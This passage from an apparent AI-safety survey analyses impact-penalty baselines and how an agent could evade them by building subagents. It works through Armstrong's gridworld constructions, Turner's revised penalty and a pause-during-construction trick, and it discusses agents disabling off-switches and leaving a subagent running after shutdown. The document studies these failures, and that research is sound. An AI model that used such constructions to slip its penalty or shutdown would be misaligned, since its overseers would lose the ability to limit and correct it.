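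Krakovna had defended rollouts as the version of the stepwise baseline worth arguing about, but within the same year a paper with her as first author preferred a different baseline for catching delayed effects. Offsetting returns under that baseline. The paper proposes to deal with it through the task reward, by rewarding every state in which the vase is intact, so an agent that puts the vase back on the belt loses the reward.

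### Waiting past the window

The yard's subagent starts work at once. A subagent that waits can let the agent avoid the penalty, depending on how the penalty treats the distant future. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment. If that moment comes nine no-ops after the building step, a subagent that moves its first crate one step after the comparison has changed nothing by then. The agent's penalty for building it is 0, and the penalty stays 0 at every later step because the agent is idle.

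The table compares this rule with the discounted sum in the yard. The extra wait is how many steps the subagent postpones its work, which otherwise runs from step 1 to step 4.

| Extra wait | Penalty, one comparison after nine no-ops | Penalty, discounted sum | Discounted task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3.10 | 3.10r |
| 7 steps | 2 | 1.48 | 1.48r |
| 9 steps | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20r |
| 20 steps | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38r |

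With the single comparison, the agent avoids the whole penalty by waiting nine steps. Waiting also delays the reward, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, building and waiting is better than working alone once β exceeds 65% of r. At γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, the threshold is only about 4% of r, because an agent that discounts so little loses almost nothing by waiting.

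With the discounted sum, the agent gains nothing by waiting. Waiting 20 steps cuts the penalty from 3.10 to 0.38, but it cuts the reward by the same factor, so if moving the crates isn't worth the penalty at step 1, it isn't worth it at step 21 either.

This protection requires the rollouts and the task to use the same discount, as they do in the formula from Krakovna and colleagues. If a designer used 0.9 in the rollouts to keep the forecasts short and 0.996 for the task, waiting 20 steps would cut the penalty by 88% but the reward by only 8%. A task with a deadline causes the same problem. If the agent gets full reward for moving the crates at any time before evening, it loses nothing by waiting until late afternoon, and the penalty shrinks with every step it waits.

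Naiff and Goel list the length of the window as one of the main problems with this kind of baseline. They consider letting the agent choose a policy for the next τ steps and comparing its outcome with τ steps of inaction. This amounts to an inaction baseline that lasts τ steps, which allows offsetting within the window and misses any later impact. They still see some merit in the compromise, because a robot that opens a door should close it a moment later, and short-term offsetting does less harm than reversing changes that people have long relied on.

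A longer window captures more of what patient subagents do, but in a world that is sensitive to small disturbances, it also captures more differences caused by the agent's ordinary movements. Lindner and colleagues observe that in such a world, even these movements lead to a very different state from the one that follows a no-op. A penalty strong enough to matter would then stop the agent from acting at all.

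### The experiments

The experimental support for rollouts comes mainly from Turner and colleagues, who tested attainable utility in five small gridworlds. They also ran an ablation study, in which they changed one design choice at a time to see which ones mattered. In each gridworld the agent could cause one particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
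- disabling its own off-switch
- putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

Apart from the version without rollouts, the attainable-utility agents planned nine steps ahead with perfect models of their worlds, and their rollouts ran to the ninth time step. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

| Version of attainable utility | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
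|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| With rollouts, only losses counted | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The off-switch gridworld tests for delayed effects. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch, and the agent can't reach its goal in time without doing so. The best outcome is therefore to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. With rollouts, the penalty compares an agent that is still running with one that has been off for several steps, and the difference is large enough to deter the agent from disabling the switch. The version without rollouts disables the switch unless the penalty weight is above 1, and at such weights the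 agent never reaches the goal in any task. The starting-state version fails for the same reason, since neither version compares the agent's prospects with what they would be after shutdown. The version that counts only losses fails because it ignores what the agent gains by avoiding shutdown.

Disabling an off-switch resembles building a subagent in that a single early action has its main effect some steps later. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that rollouts catch effects that follow a short, known delay. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts reached the relevant events. In this gridworld, shutdown always came after two steps, well inside the rollout window, whereas an agent that builds a subagent can decide when the subagent will start work.

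These agents could only move in four directions or do nothing, so none of them could build anything. The agents in the gridworlds of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* had the same choices. In the paper that introduced the rollout value, Krakovna and colleagues couldn't run their recursive version on the off-switch task, which didn't meet their assumption of determinism.

Later work has extended the method without closing this gap. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility to larger worlds and needed only a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline partly because an agent that does nothing then receives no penalty, which is the property Armstrong's idle builder exploits.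 Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by comparing overseers' scores for a proposed action with their scores for a cautious default. The formula contains no rollouts, so any foresight about a subagent would have to come from the overseers.

There seems to be no experiment in which an agent under a rollout baseline can build another agent, although such an experiment may exist outside the literature on side effects. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) predicts that where resources are limited and the future is uncertain, a penalty for losing flexibility would lead an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. He adds that in some competitive situations, the winning move is to build a subagent that nobody can stop.

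## The view that fixed baselines limit a subagent's effects but not its power

Unlike a rollout baseline, the starting-state and inaction baselines don't have to predict what a subagent will do, because they penalize its changes as they happen. Armstrong accepts that this blocks the simplest way around the penalty, which is for the agent to build a subagent and then stand idle. He argues that how much the subagent is restrained depends on the deviation measure. A world-variable measure restrains the subagent as tightly as it restrains the agent. Attainable utility keeps the subagent from doing certain things but does little to stop it from becoming powerful.

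### Why idling no longer helps

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for idling because the baseline state contains the subagent too. The fixed baselines leave out everything the agent has done, including building the subagent, so neither contains one. If the agent idles while the subagent works, the actual state keeps moving away from both fixed baselines.

No crate in the yard moves by itself, so every crate stays in its place under both fixed baselines. As before, suppose an agent working alone also waits until step 1.

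| Step | Crates out of place | Crates out of place in the baseline | Deviation, agent moves them | Deviation, subagent moves them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 and later | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns are identical, as Armstrong expects of any world-variable measure in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.

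The deviation of 4 recurs at every later step, so the builder's discounted penalty totals 30.95, ten times the 3.10 it incurs under the rollout baseline. The two baselines add up the same deviations, but the rollout value multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here. A designer can get the same incentives from a fixed baseline by making β a tenth as large. At β = 0.05r, an agent earns 1.72r by starting work at step 0 and 1.55r by building a subagent, so building is again the worse choice. These returns are the same as with rollouts at β = 0.5r.

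Armstrong mentions one technical exception. An agent might want to build a subagent far away, where its work affects none of the chosen readings. In the yard example, the subagent could move crates in the yard next door, which the count leaves out. But the agent could walk next door and move those crates itself, so the exception results from the choice of readings.

Long-running comparisons with a fixed baseline are difficult because small disturbances grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want this to count as a high impact, since any small event could have swung the result, so they compare the probabilities of outcomes as judged beforehand. The breakfast hardly changes Alice's chances. By contrast,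 a subagent built to move four crates raises the probability of finding four crates out of place from almost 0 to almost 1, so its work still counts.

Even a world-variable measure doesn't measure power directly. If the subagent spends a year acquiring the means to flatten the whole district, the number of misplaced crates stays at zero as long as it leaves the crates alone. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the large number of readings to catch such preparations early, whichever machine makes them.

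### Eight steps from the red button

The results are less clear-cut with an agent-indexed measure. Armstrong works them out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, using the gridworld with the blue task button and the red auxiliary button. The agent starts eight steps from the red button and can reach the blue one by two routes. A short corridor takes 9 turns but passes beside the red button. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and keeps the agent at least eight steps from the red button. A one-way door just before the blue button prevents robots from turning back towards the red one.

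If the agent does nothing, nothing in this world changes, so the two fixed baselines coincide. At γ = 0.9, the agent's attainable utility in the baseline is always 0.9⁸ = 0.430. Armstrong begins with a penalty that counts only gains:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = max( V(sₜ) − 0.430, 0 )

An agent standing beside the red button could press it in one step, so its attainable utility there is 0.9 and the deviation is 0.47. If β is large, the agent avoids the short corridor and takes the winding one. The task reward then comes 28 turns later, so it is worth only 0.052.

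A subagent can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns, for a reward of 0.387. On the way it stands beside the red button, where the agent would have incurred the penalty. But V is the most that the *agent* could collect, and the agent is still eight steps away.

| Beside the red button | Agent's attainable utility | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.430 | 0 |
| the agent | 0.900 | 0.470 |
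| a subagent that ignores the agent's orders | 0.430 | 0 |
| a subagent that obeys the agent's orders | 0.900 | 0.470 |

The agent gets more reward by building the subagent than by walking, as long as building it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty itself. If building it takes five turns, the task reward is worth 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229, more than four times what the agent gets by walking.

Armstrong then removes the one-way door, which strengthens the case for building a subagent. The last stretch of the winding corridor now brings the agent within seven, six, five and four steps of the red button. The deviations on those squares add up to 0.53. The agent can no longer reach the blue button without some penalty, but it can still send a subagent there without one. Building one could therefore be the best plan even if construction incurred a moderate penalty.

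### Giving up control

The last row of the table shows why the subagent has to be outside the agent's control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south" as it passes the red button, the agent could have the button pressed in one turn without moving, so the agent's attainable utility would rise to 0.9. To avoid this increase, an obedient subagent would have to take the winding corridor, as the agent would. Armstrong concludes that an agent can use a subagent to get around this penalty only by giving up some of its control. If the agent has complete control, the subagent's actions are in effect its own, and its attainable utility includes them.

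The same condition applies during construction. If the agent can still reprogram a nearly finished robot, it could send that robot to the red button. Armstrong's agent therefore settles the program early, makes it hard to change, and attaches the legs last. *In theory*, another post from the same series, identifies the order of work as the key requirement. The agent must choose the right policy and build the subagent around it, instead of building a general-purpose machine and then giving it instructions.

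The subagent's program is similar to the one in the stepwise case. The subagent does nothing until it sees that the agent isn't heading for the red button, then starts the task. Under a fixed baseline it has to respect some restrictions for as long as it runs, whereas under the stepwise baseline it was completely free once it started the task.

### From "do not be able to" to "do not do"

To find out what these restrictions are, Armstrong moves the red button into the short corridor, where any robot passing through must step on it. Once a subagent sets off down the corridor, the agent's best way to get the button pressed is to wait. The agent's attainable utility climbs from 0.478, when the subagent is seven steps away, to 1 when it arrives. The deviations along the way add up to 2.25, while the task reward is at most 1, so the subagent has to go the long way round unless β is small.

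So the subagent may stand next to the red button but may not press it. Armstrong proves a general version of this, which comes down to comparing three quantities for each auxiliary reward:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value as the subagent walks past the button |
|---|---|---|
| v | what the agent and subagent will actually collect | 0 |
| V | the most the agent could collect, given how the subagent will respond | 0.430 |
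| W | the most they could collect if both tried | 0.900 |

These values always satisfy v ≤ V ≤ W. V is at least v because the agent's options include whatever it is actually going to do, and W is at least V because it also allows the subagent to act differently. A penalty on gains limits V, and therefore v, so the two machines can't collect much of the auxiliary reward. But the penalty doesn't limit W, which can be larger than V. W is the combined power of the two machines, which the designer wanted to keep low.

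A variant of the red button example shows more clearly that the agent must not become more able to trigger the auxiliary reward, whereas the subagent only has to avoid triggering it. In this variant, the reward is triggered only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can cross the button without penalty by stopping on it for two turns. The agent can't do the same, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it wanted the reward, in which case it would leave after one turn.

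In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong writes that with this change, attainable utility roughly becomes twenty billion questions. The comparison is generous to attainable utility, whose designer might supply a handful of random rewards instead of billions of chosen readings, because the rewards only have to register changes in ability. Armstrong expects that unless the auxiliary rewards are chosen as carefully as the readings, a subagent could probably become very powerful without noticeably affecting the rewards, and could then control them completely.

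### Power that the penalty misses

The world with the glowing squares, where a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, shows that the remaining restriction may have little effect. Let the auxiliary reward for standing on the red button be 10. The agent starts two moves from the nearest glowing square and needs a third move to teleport, so its attainable utility is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The baseline value stays at 7.29 because nothing changes if the agent idles.

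If the agent steps on a glowing square, it could be on the red button one move later. This raises its attainable utility to 9, a deviation of 1.71 at every step that it stays one move from the button, so the agent has good reason to stay farther away.

If a subagent that doesn't take orders steps on the glowing square instead, the agent's attainable utility is still 7.29, so the deviation is zero. The subagent can now go anywhere. Armstrong writes in the same comments that the agent may not press the red button or gain the ability to teleport, but the subagent is barred only from pressing the button.

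The red button is a good test of whether the agent has gained the power to teleport, but it barely restricts what a robot may do. The subagent can act anywhere in the world except on one square.

A different auxiliary reward would have detected this. If the reward were for any robot teleporting, the subagent would collect it on its first jump, so the agent's attainable utility would rise before that jump. But the designer would have to know beforehand that teleporting was the danger. Attainable utility was meant to detect power of any kind without such knowledge, by using arbitrary goals.

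### Penalizing losses of power

So far the penalty has counted only gains. A penalty on losses instead subtracts reward whenever the agent could achieve less than in the baseline, which puts a floor under V. W is never lower than V, so the floor also holds for the two machines together, and a subagent can't help the agent get around this kind of penalty.

Armstrong's example is consistent with this view, though at first it seems to contradict it. He places the red button off the winding corridor, 15 steps from the agent, so the baseline value is 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206. The agent incurs a penalty on any square more than 15 steps from the red button, so it has to take the long route to the blue button. A subagent can take the short route while the agent stays where it is. An intact agent at its starting point can still reach the red button in 15 steps, so it has lost none of the ability that the penalty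 protects.

To check that this is the right explanation, Armstrong changes the world so that the subagent has no legs of its own. The agent must give away its only pair, and can then no longer reach the red button by itself. If the subagent is independent, there are two possibilities:

- The subagent doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns. The agent can't get the button pressed, so its attainable utility is 0 and the deviation is 0.206 at every step. With discounting, the penalties from then on add up to 2.06, again more than the task is worth.
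- The subagent does go to the red button in time. The agent's attainable utility rises as it approaches, which this penalty ignores. But the button works only once. After the press, the attainable utility is 0 and the same penalty recurs at every step.

An obedient subagent avoids both outcomes. As long as the agent could order the subagent to the red button in time, the agent's attainable utility stays high enough, even if the agent has no legs. The agent then orders the subagent to the blue button instead.

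Under a penalty on losses, the agent therefore needs a subagent that it controls, whereas under a penalty on gains it is better off with one that it doesn't control. The agent could even help that subagent dismantle it, because a dismantled agent can't gain power.

### Penalizing both

Turner and colleagues' version of attainable utility counts gains and losses alike, so the agent must keep the actual auxiliary reward low while remaining able to raise it. Armstrong compares this to a person who must carry very little cash but always be able to get more, and who can do so by spending the cash and keeping a bank card.

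In the gridworld, the equivalent is a subagent that obeys slowly. Suppose the agent starts eight steps from the red button and gives its only legs to the subagent. The subagent stays within eight steps of the button and will press it if ordered, but always takes exactly eight turns to do so. If it is standing next to the button, it waits seven turns first. The agent's attainable utility is 0.430, the same as in the baseline. The agent never gives the order, and the subagent can work on the task as long as it stays within eight steps of the button.

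*In theory* gives a general reason to expect that such a subagent exists. Suppose that for each auxiliary reward, the subagent could help enough to raise the agent's attainable utility above the baseline, or obstruct enough to push it below. Some behaviour in between should then leave it exactly at the baseline. If no other behaviour does, the subagent can choose randomly between helping and obstructing. For example, if helping gives 0.9 and obstructing gives 0, helping with probability 0.478 gives an expected value of 0.430. As in the stepwise case, the subagent can prepare a separate response for each auxiliary reward.

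Armstrong imagines an extreme case in which the agent is shut in a box inside the subagent. The subagent has promised to obey the agent in certain circumstances, which will never arise because the agent will never speak. The penalty on the agent stays low, and the subagent is effectively the same agent with fewer restrictions.

These constructions use a single auxiliary reward and a world of a few dozen squares. Armstrong acknowledges that with many rewards, the subagent would have to meet many conditions at once. He argues that if a human can find solutions in simple cases, a much more capable agent with many more possible actions could probably find them in harder ones. This is reasonable, but the examples don't establish how the constructions scale.

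### Armstrong's summary tables

Armstrong's short post *Subagents and impact measures* presents his results in tables. One table shows whether an agent that already has a subagent can neutralise the penalty.

| Deviation measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| World-variable | yes | no |
| Agent-indexed, losses penalized | yes | no |
| Agent-indexed, gains penalized | yes | mostly |

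The word "mostly" is there because the subagent still can't freely collect the auxiliary rewards. The other table applies the results to the three main proposals under the inaction baseline, and also shows whether the agent could build a subagent without a penalty.

| Proposal | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | yes | no |
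| Relative reachability | yes | no |
| Attainable utility | probably | mostly |

Building a subagent can incur a larger total penalty under a fixed baseline than under a stepwise one. Suppose that construction uses up some material and lowers the agent's attainable utility by 0.05. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the agent incurs this penalty once. Under the fixed inaction baseline, it incurs the penalty at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.5 at γ = 0.9, unless the subagent makes up the shortfall. The agent therefore has to build more carefully, or build a subagent that can quickly repair the damage.

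Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility much more than that of relative reachability. Attainable utility was supposed to control an agent by limiting its power, and a subagent largely defeats this. Relative reachability was supposed to control side effects by keeping many states within the agent's reach, and a subagent does not defeat that aim. To keep impact low, he would have preferred the opposite result.

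He adds that, technically, the difference comes from whether the penalty counts gains or losses, not from what it measures. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that a designer could make relative reachability count gains as well, or make attainable utility count only losses. One commenter on Armstrong's tables suggested fixing attainable utility by using an auxiliary reward for each state, which would bring it close to relative reachability. The reply was that the two measures formally have the same subagent problem, but differ in practice because one aims for low power and the other for high power. Changing the rewards without changing whether the penalty counts gains or losses would leave the problem in place.

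### Which measure suffers more

Before Armstrong had worked out these cases, Krakovna told him that she expected the inaction baseline to protect attainable utility as well as relative reachability. She was right that it stops an agent from cancelling every penalty by standing idle, whichever measure the designer uses. She was also right that it protects relative reachability in its usual form. Her expectation about attainable utility holds for losses of power but not for gains. Armstrong was surprised that it held even for losses.

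How much the other half matters depends on what the penalty is for. With the rollout baseline, the version of attainable utility that counted only losses failed in just one of the five gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the one with the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern on that task with the inaction baseline. The versions of both measures that counted only losses disabled the switch, while the versions that counted all changes left it alone. (This didn't carry over to another off-switch gridworld, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending.)

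With subagents, the penalty therefore still protects crates and vases but no longer deters an agent from avoiding shutdown. If designers mainly want to prevent accidental damage, Krakovna's expectation is nearly right. If they want to stop a capable agent from gaining power, Armstrong's objection is decisive against attainable utility unless they choose auxiliary rewards that a powerful subagent would be bound to collect.

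For example, suppose the only auxiliary reward is for the agent itself staying on. The agent could leave an independent subagent running and then accept shutdown. The agent's attainable utility would be zero, as in the baseline, so the penalty would be zero. If the reward were instead for any machine staying on, the penalty would reflect the subagent, because the subagent would earn that reward by running.

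Relative reachability also protects less than Armstrong's "no" might suggest. It preserves the ability to reach a state, not the state itself. Suppose an obedient subagent breaks a vase but could restore it on request, as quickly as the agent could have reached a state with an intact vase in the baseline. Every such state is as reachable as in the baseline, so there is no penalty, even if the agent never makes the request and the vase stays broken. A single agent with the same skill would also avoid the penalty. But a penalty on losses doesn't limit how capable the subagent becomes, and the more it could repair, the more damage it can leave unrepaired without penalty. A penalty based on the number of broken vases, compared with the same baseline, would apply at every step until someone mended the vase.

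## The view that the measured quantity should change, not the baseline

Given Armstrong's objection, designers can save attainable utility only by choosing auxiliary rewards that a powerful subagent would be bound to collect. In 2020 Turner proposed an obvious one, the agent's own task reward. His revised penalty keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but changes the quantity the agent compares with it.

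### Power that serves the agent's own goal

Turner conjectures that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give an agent reasons to gain power. If he is right, a penalty only has to make gaining power unattractive and doesn't have to be defined in terms of human values. An auxiliary reward for staying switched on looks like a good measure of power, since an agent that hoards resources or prevents its own shutdown also gets better at staying on.

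But the agent wants power for its own task, and survival is only a proxy for that power. A capable agent may find a plan that greatly improves its prospects at the task without changing its measured ability to survive. Turner's example is a machine much like Armstrong's self-dismantling subagent. The machine steps in only if the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, and then holds the agent to its original prospects of survival. The teleporting subagent in *Appendix* exploits the same gap between power for the task and measured ability to survive.

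Turner's fix is to penalize the agent for becoming better able to do its own task. The measured quantity is now that ability itself, so the agent can't become more able without increasing the measured quantity.

### Four changes to the penalty

Let V(s) be the most task reward the agent could collect from state s, and Q(s, a) the most it could collect if it took action a first. Turner's starting point is a version of attainable utility that divides by the value of doing nothing:

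λ · | Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op) | / Q(s, no-op)

Here Q refers to an auxiliary reward, and λ is the penalty weight.

An invented workshop shows what each of his changes does. An agent earns 1 for every paperclip and can make one per turn by hand. It also has a kit for a machine that takes one turn to install and then lets it make two clips per turn, the most the wire supply allows. It could instead bend the kit into three clips at once and carry on by hand. At γ = 0.9, two clips per turn forever are worth 20 and one per turn is worth 10. The best plan is to install the machine first, so V is 0.9 × 20 = 18. A no-op delays that plan by a turn, so Q(s, no-op) is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

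| Version of the penalty | Make a clip by hand | Install the machine | Bend the kit into clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward as the auxiliary reward | 0.06λ | 0.11λ | 0.26λ |
| Immediate reward dropped | 0 | 0.12λ | 0.49λ |
| Scaled by the cost of doing nothing | 0 | 1.11λ | 4.44λ |
| Only increases counted | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 |

When the auxiliary reward is the task reward itself, the agent is penalized just for earning reward, as the example of the clip made by hand shows. Turner therefore drops the immediate reward and compares only what the agent could collect from the next turn onwards. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if the agent can safely take whatever reward it can get immediately.

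The third change concerns the denominator. Dividing by the value of doing nothing makes the penalty shrink as the agent becomes more powerful, which is the wrong way round. Turner also suspects that going from 90% to 99% of the possible reward takes far more power than going from 50% to 90%, so small differences near the top should count heavily. He divides instead by V(s) − Q(s, no-op), the amount the agent would lose by wasting a turn. Finally, he counts only increases. A cautious agent will often pass up chances to do better at its task, and he doesn't want to penalize it for that. The result is

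λ · max( V(sₐ) − V(N(s)), 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, no-op) )

where sₐ is the state after action a and N(s) is again the state after a no-op. In a world with chance, averages replace the two values in the numerator.

In the workshop, this works as Turner hopes. Neither making clips by hand nor bending the kit into clips ever incurs a penalty, so the agent can earn 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 by doing both. Installing the machine earns 18 − 1.11λ, which is less than 12 once λ is above 5.4. The agent then bends the kit into clips and keeps making more by hand.

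### The bound

An agent under this penalty maximizes penalized reward, which is the task reward minus the penalty. Because the penalty is never negative, the most penalized reward the agent could collect from any state s is at most V(s), the most task reward it could collect from there. Turner uses this bound to answer the worry that the agent could trick the measurement of V and still get much better at what it actually maximizes. If V doesn't rise, the bound doesn't rise either.

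Turner thinks this also removes the motive for building a subagent to neutralize the penalty. Such a subagent would have to ensure that no action ever left the agent better placed than a no-op would. This would also limit the agent's ability to earn task reward, which was its only reason to want power. Turner allows that an agent might build a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations in V, though he sees easier ways to do that than building something omnipotent.

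The bound sets a maximum, but an agent could still use a trick to get closer to it. With λ at 8, the workshop agent can collect 18 in task reward but only 12 in penalized reward if it does the work itself. A trick that raised the 12 towards 18 would not violate the bound. Turner mentions this possibility in a footnote and doesn't think it matters much.

The argument also assumes an agent that maximizes its penalized reward. Turner has since added a warning to the proposal that treating reward as specifying a trained system's goal is a misconception. He now thinks of reward mainly as something that shapes what a system learns.

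### The off-switch check

Turner tested the new penalty in the off-switch gridworld from his earlier experiments. The old stepwise penalty without rollouts had failed there whenever λ was at most 1, because disabling the switch incurred almost no penalty. The only large penalty, about λ, came when the agent reached the goal and received a reward of 1, because reaching the goal ends the episode and eliminates every auxiliary reward. Under the new penalty, the agent resists correction only when λ is at most 0.125.

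The formula explains the improvement. In a deterministic world where the reward comes at the end of a walk, each step towards the goal is the best available action but gives no immediate reward. So V(s) = γV(sₐ), and the fraction in the penalty is exactly 1/γ, however small the difference it measures. The agent loses slightly more than λ per step, so when λ is 0.125, about eight such steps cancel a reward of 1. The last step isn't penalized, because finishing the task doesn't increase the reward the agent can collect afterwards.

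This makes the check less impressive than the drop from 1 to 0.125 suggests. An agent facing an equally long walk with no off-switch in the way would also stay where it was at any higher λ. The test can't distinguish an agent that accepts correction from one that stays because the penalty for the walk is too high.

Krakovna made a broader version of this complaint. She expected the penalty to make an agent either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ, and she considered one gridworld far too little evidence. The workshop shows that an agent can do something in between when a modest plan earns reward along the way. Her prediction is right for the walk, where all the reward comes at the end.

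Her second objection, which no choice of λ can resolve, was that the new penalty ignores everything that doesn't affect the agent's own task. An AI that earns its reward by designing viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at the job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Turner replied that he was concerned with superintelligent systems, which would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over them. That doesn't address the virus example, where the AI causes the catastrophe without seeking power. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, argued that auxiliary rewards had been a good, if imperfect, proxy for power and that Turner had discarded that proxy. Turner later wrote that he was sympathetic to such criticism and that there might be a better way to express the idea.

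### A pause during construction

A commenter called Ofer raised the objection about subagents, and Armstrong put it to Turner in private correspondence. As before, an agent that takes only no-ops incurs no penalty once a subagent exists. The objection adds a way for the agent to build the subagent without penalty too.

Suppose the subagent takes N turns to build, and the agent designs it to behave differently depending on when it is finished. If it is finished in N turns, it restrains the agent for one turn before starting on the task. If it is finished in N + 1 turns, it starts at once. The agent can therefore pause once during construction without losing anything, so a building step leaves the agent no better placed than a no-op would.

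This calculation is for a three-turn construction. The workshop has no kit or hand tools for now, so only the subagent can make clips, and it makes two per turn. The table shows V at the start of the next turn, assuming the agent hasn't paused before.

| Turn | No clause, after building | No clause, after pausing | With clause, after building | With clause, after pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 14.58 | 14.58 | 14.58 |
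| 1 | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The clause removes the penalty of 1.11λ that each building step would otherwise incur, because V never increases relative to a pause and the numerator of the penalty is therefore zero throughout. But the subagent then starts work at turn 4 instead of turn 3, which reduces the value of the whole plan from 14.58 to 13.12.

However, the denominator is zero too. Building and pausing are equally good, so the agent would lose nothing by wasting a turn. Turner's rule for this situation is that the agent does nothing if doing nothing is optimal. Taken literally, the rule defeats the trick in this form. The agent has to pause at turn 0, which uses up its spare turn, and every building step after that incurs the full penalty of 1.11λ. If the agent rewrites the clause to allow another pause, the tie returns and the rule makes it pause again,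 so it never finishes. Making the building steps very slightly better than pausing doesn't help either, because the numerator and denominator are then both tiny and the penalty returns to 1.11λ.

But Armstrong assumed only that building the subagent was close to the best plan, and the trick works if there is a better one. If the workshop again contains the kit and the hand tools, and the last building step uses up the kit, then the best plan for the task at every turn of the construction is to abandon the subagent and install the machine, which is worth 18. A building step and a pause both postpone this by one turn, so V is 18 after either. The denominator is 18 − 16.2 = 1.8, Turner's rule doesn't apply, and the penalty is zero. The clause is needed only at the last building step, where it keeps V at 18, whereas a subagent that started immediately would raise V to 20.

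| Plan | Total reward minus penalty |
|---|---|
| Bend the kit, then make clips by hand | 12 |
| Install the machine | 18 − 1.11λ |
| Build the subagent, then idle | 13.12 |

For any λ above about 4.4, the agent does best by building the subagent. The workshop then produces two clips per turn, as if the agent had installed the machine. Turner suggests finding λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This wouldn't prevent the problem here, because the subagent plan incurs no penalty at any λ and would be the first useful behavior the designers saw.

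The bound holds throughout. V rises from 18 to 20, but this happens while the subagent is restraining the agent, and the same rise occurs in the baseline. Turner had pictured a subagent that kept its builder weak indefinitely, which would be pointless. This subagent restrains its builder for a single turn and then earns the task reward itself.

The example also shows why V is an awkward measure of power. V already includes the best plan open to the agent, however drastic, so it is high before the agent has done anything. Armstrong made this point in a discussion of attainable utility generally, arguing that an agent's potential power is enormous from the start and that the penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning it into actual power.

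### Back to the measurement of inaction

Turner accepted the objection and concluded that after his change of auxiliary reward, the next weak point was the exact way the design measures inaction. He reached this conclusion even though his proposal was meant to leave the baseline alone. Earlier in the same argument, he had called the choice of no-op unimportant and thought a randomly selected action would work just as well, provided it didn't systematically help the agent.

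He didn't think the problem was fatal. He wrote that critics had declared attainable utility doomed several times before, and that each time the fault had turned out to be a design choice he could fix. He conceded that this problem had survived all his other improvements, but he took that as only weak evidence that it was harder. Armstrong later traced the problem to something more general than subagents.

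### A low-impact term among stricter goals

A later proposal returns to auxiliary rewards and gives the impact penalty a smaller job. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims at corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown and builds only successors that do so too. The agent has five goals in strict order:

1. wait for human approval before acting
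2. keep the off-switch usable
3. make only true statements
4. have a low impact
5. do the task

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no gain at the task can make up for a failure at a higher goal. The low-impact term comes from attainable utility but uses the agent's beliefs about the state, since the agent can't observe all of it. The term averages the changes in the expected values of a set of auxiliary functions of the state.

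The baseline differs between the two versions of the paper. In the 2025 preprint, the no-op leaves the whole world unchanged, so the agent compares its beliefs after an action with its beliefs just before. In the yard with the four crates, this comparison would count every crate the subagent moved, even while the builder stood idle. It would also count changes that neither of them caused. The version Nayebi published in February 2026 lets the world keep changing during the no-op and names the stepwise inaction baseline. The penalty then no longer counts unrelated changes, but the idle builder is again exempt from it.

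The protection against subagents therefore has to come from the first goal, which requires the agent to propose building a subagent and wait for a person to agree, and from a rule that every new agent inherits the five goals. Nayebi builds this rule into the definition of the creating action. The main theorem covers agents that can create other agents over many rounds. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact it should have avoided. The bound grows with the errors in the learned goals and in the agent's planning, and is zero if there are none. But the theorem assumes that successors are corrigible. It doesn't show that an agent free to choose a successor's goals would choose these five.

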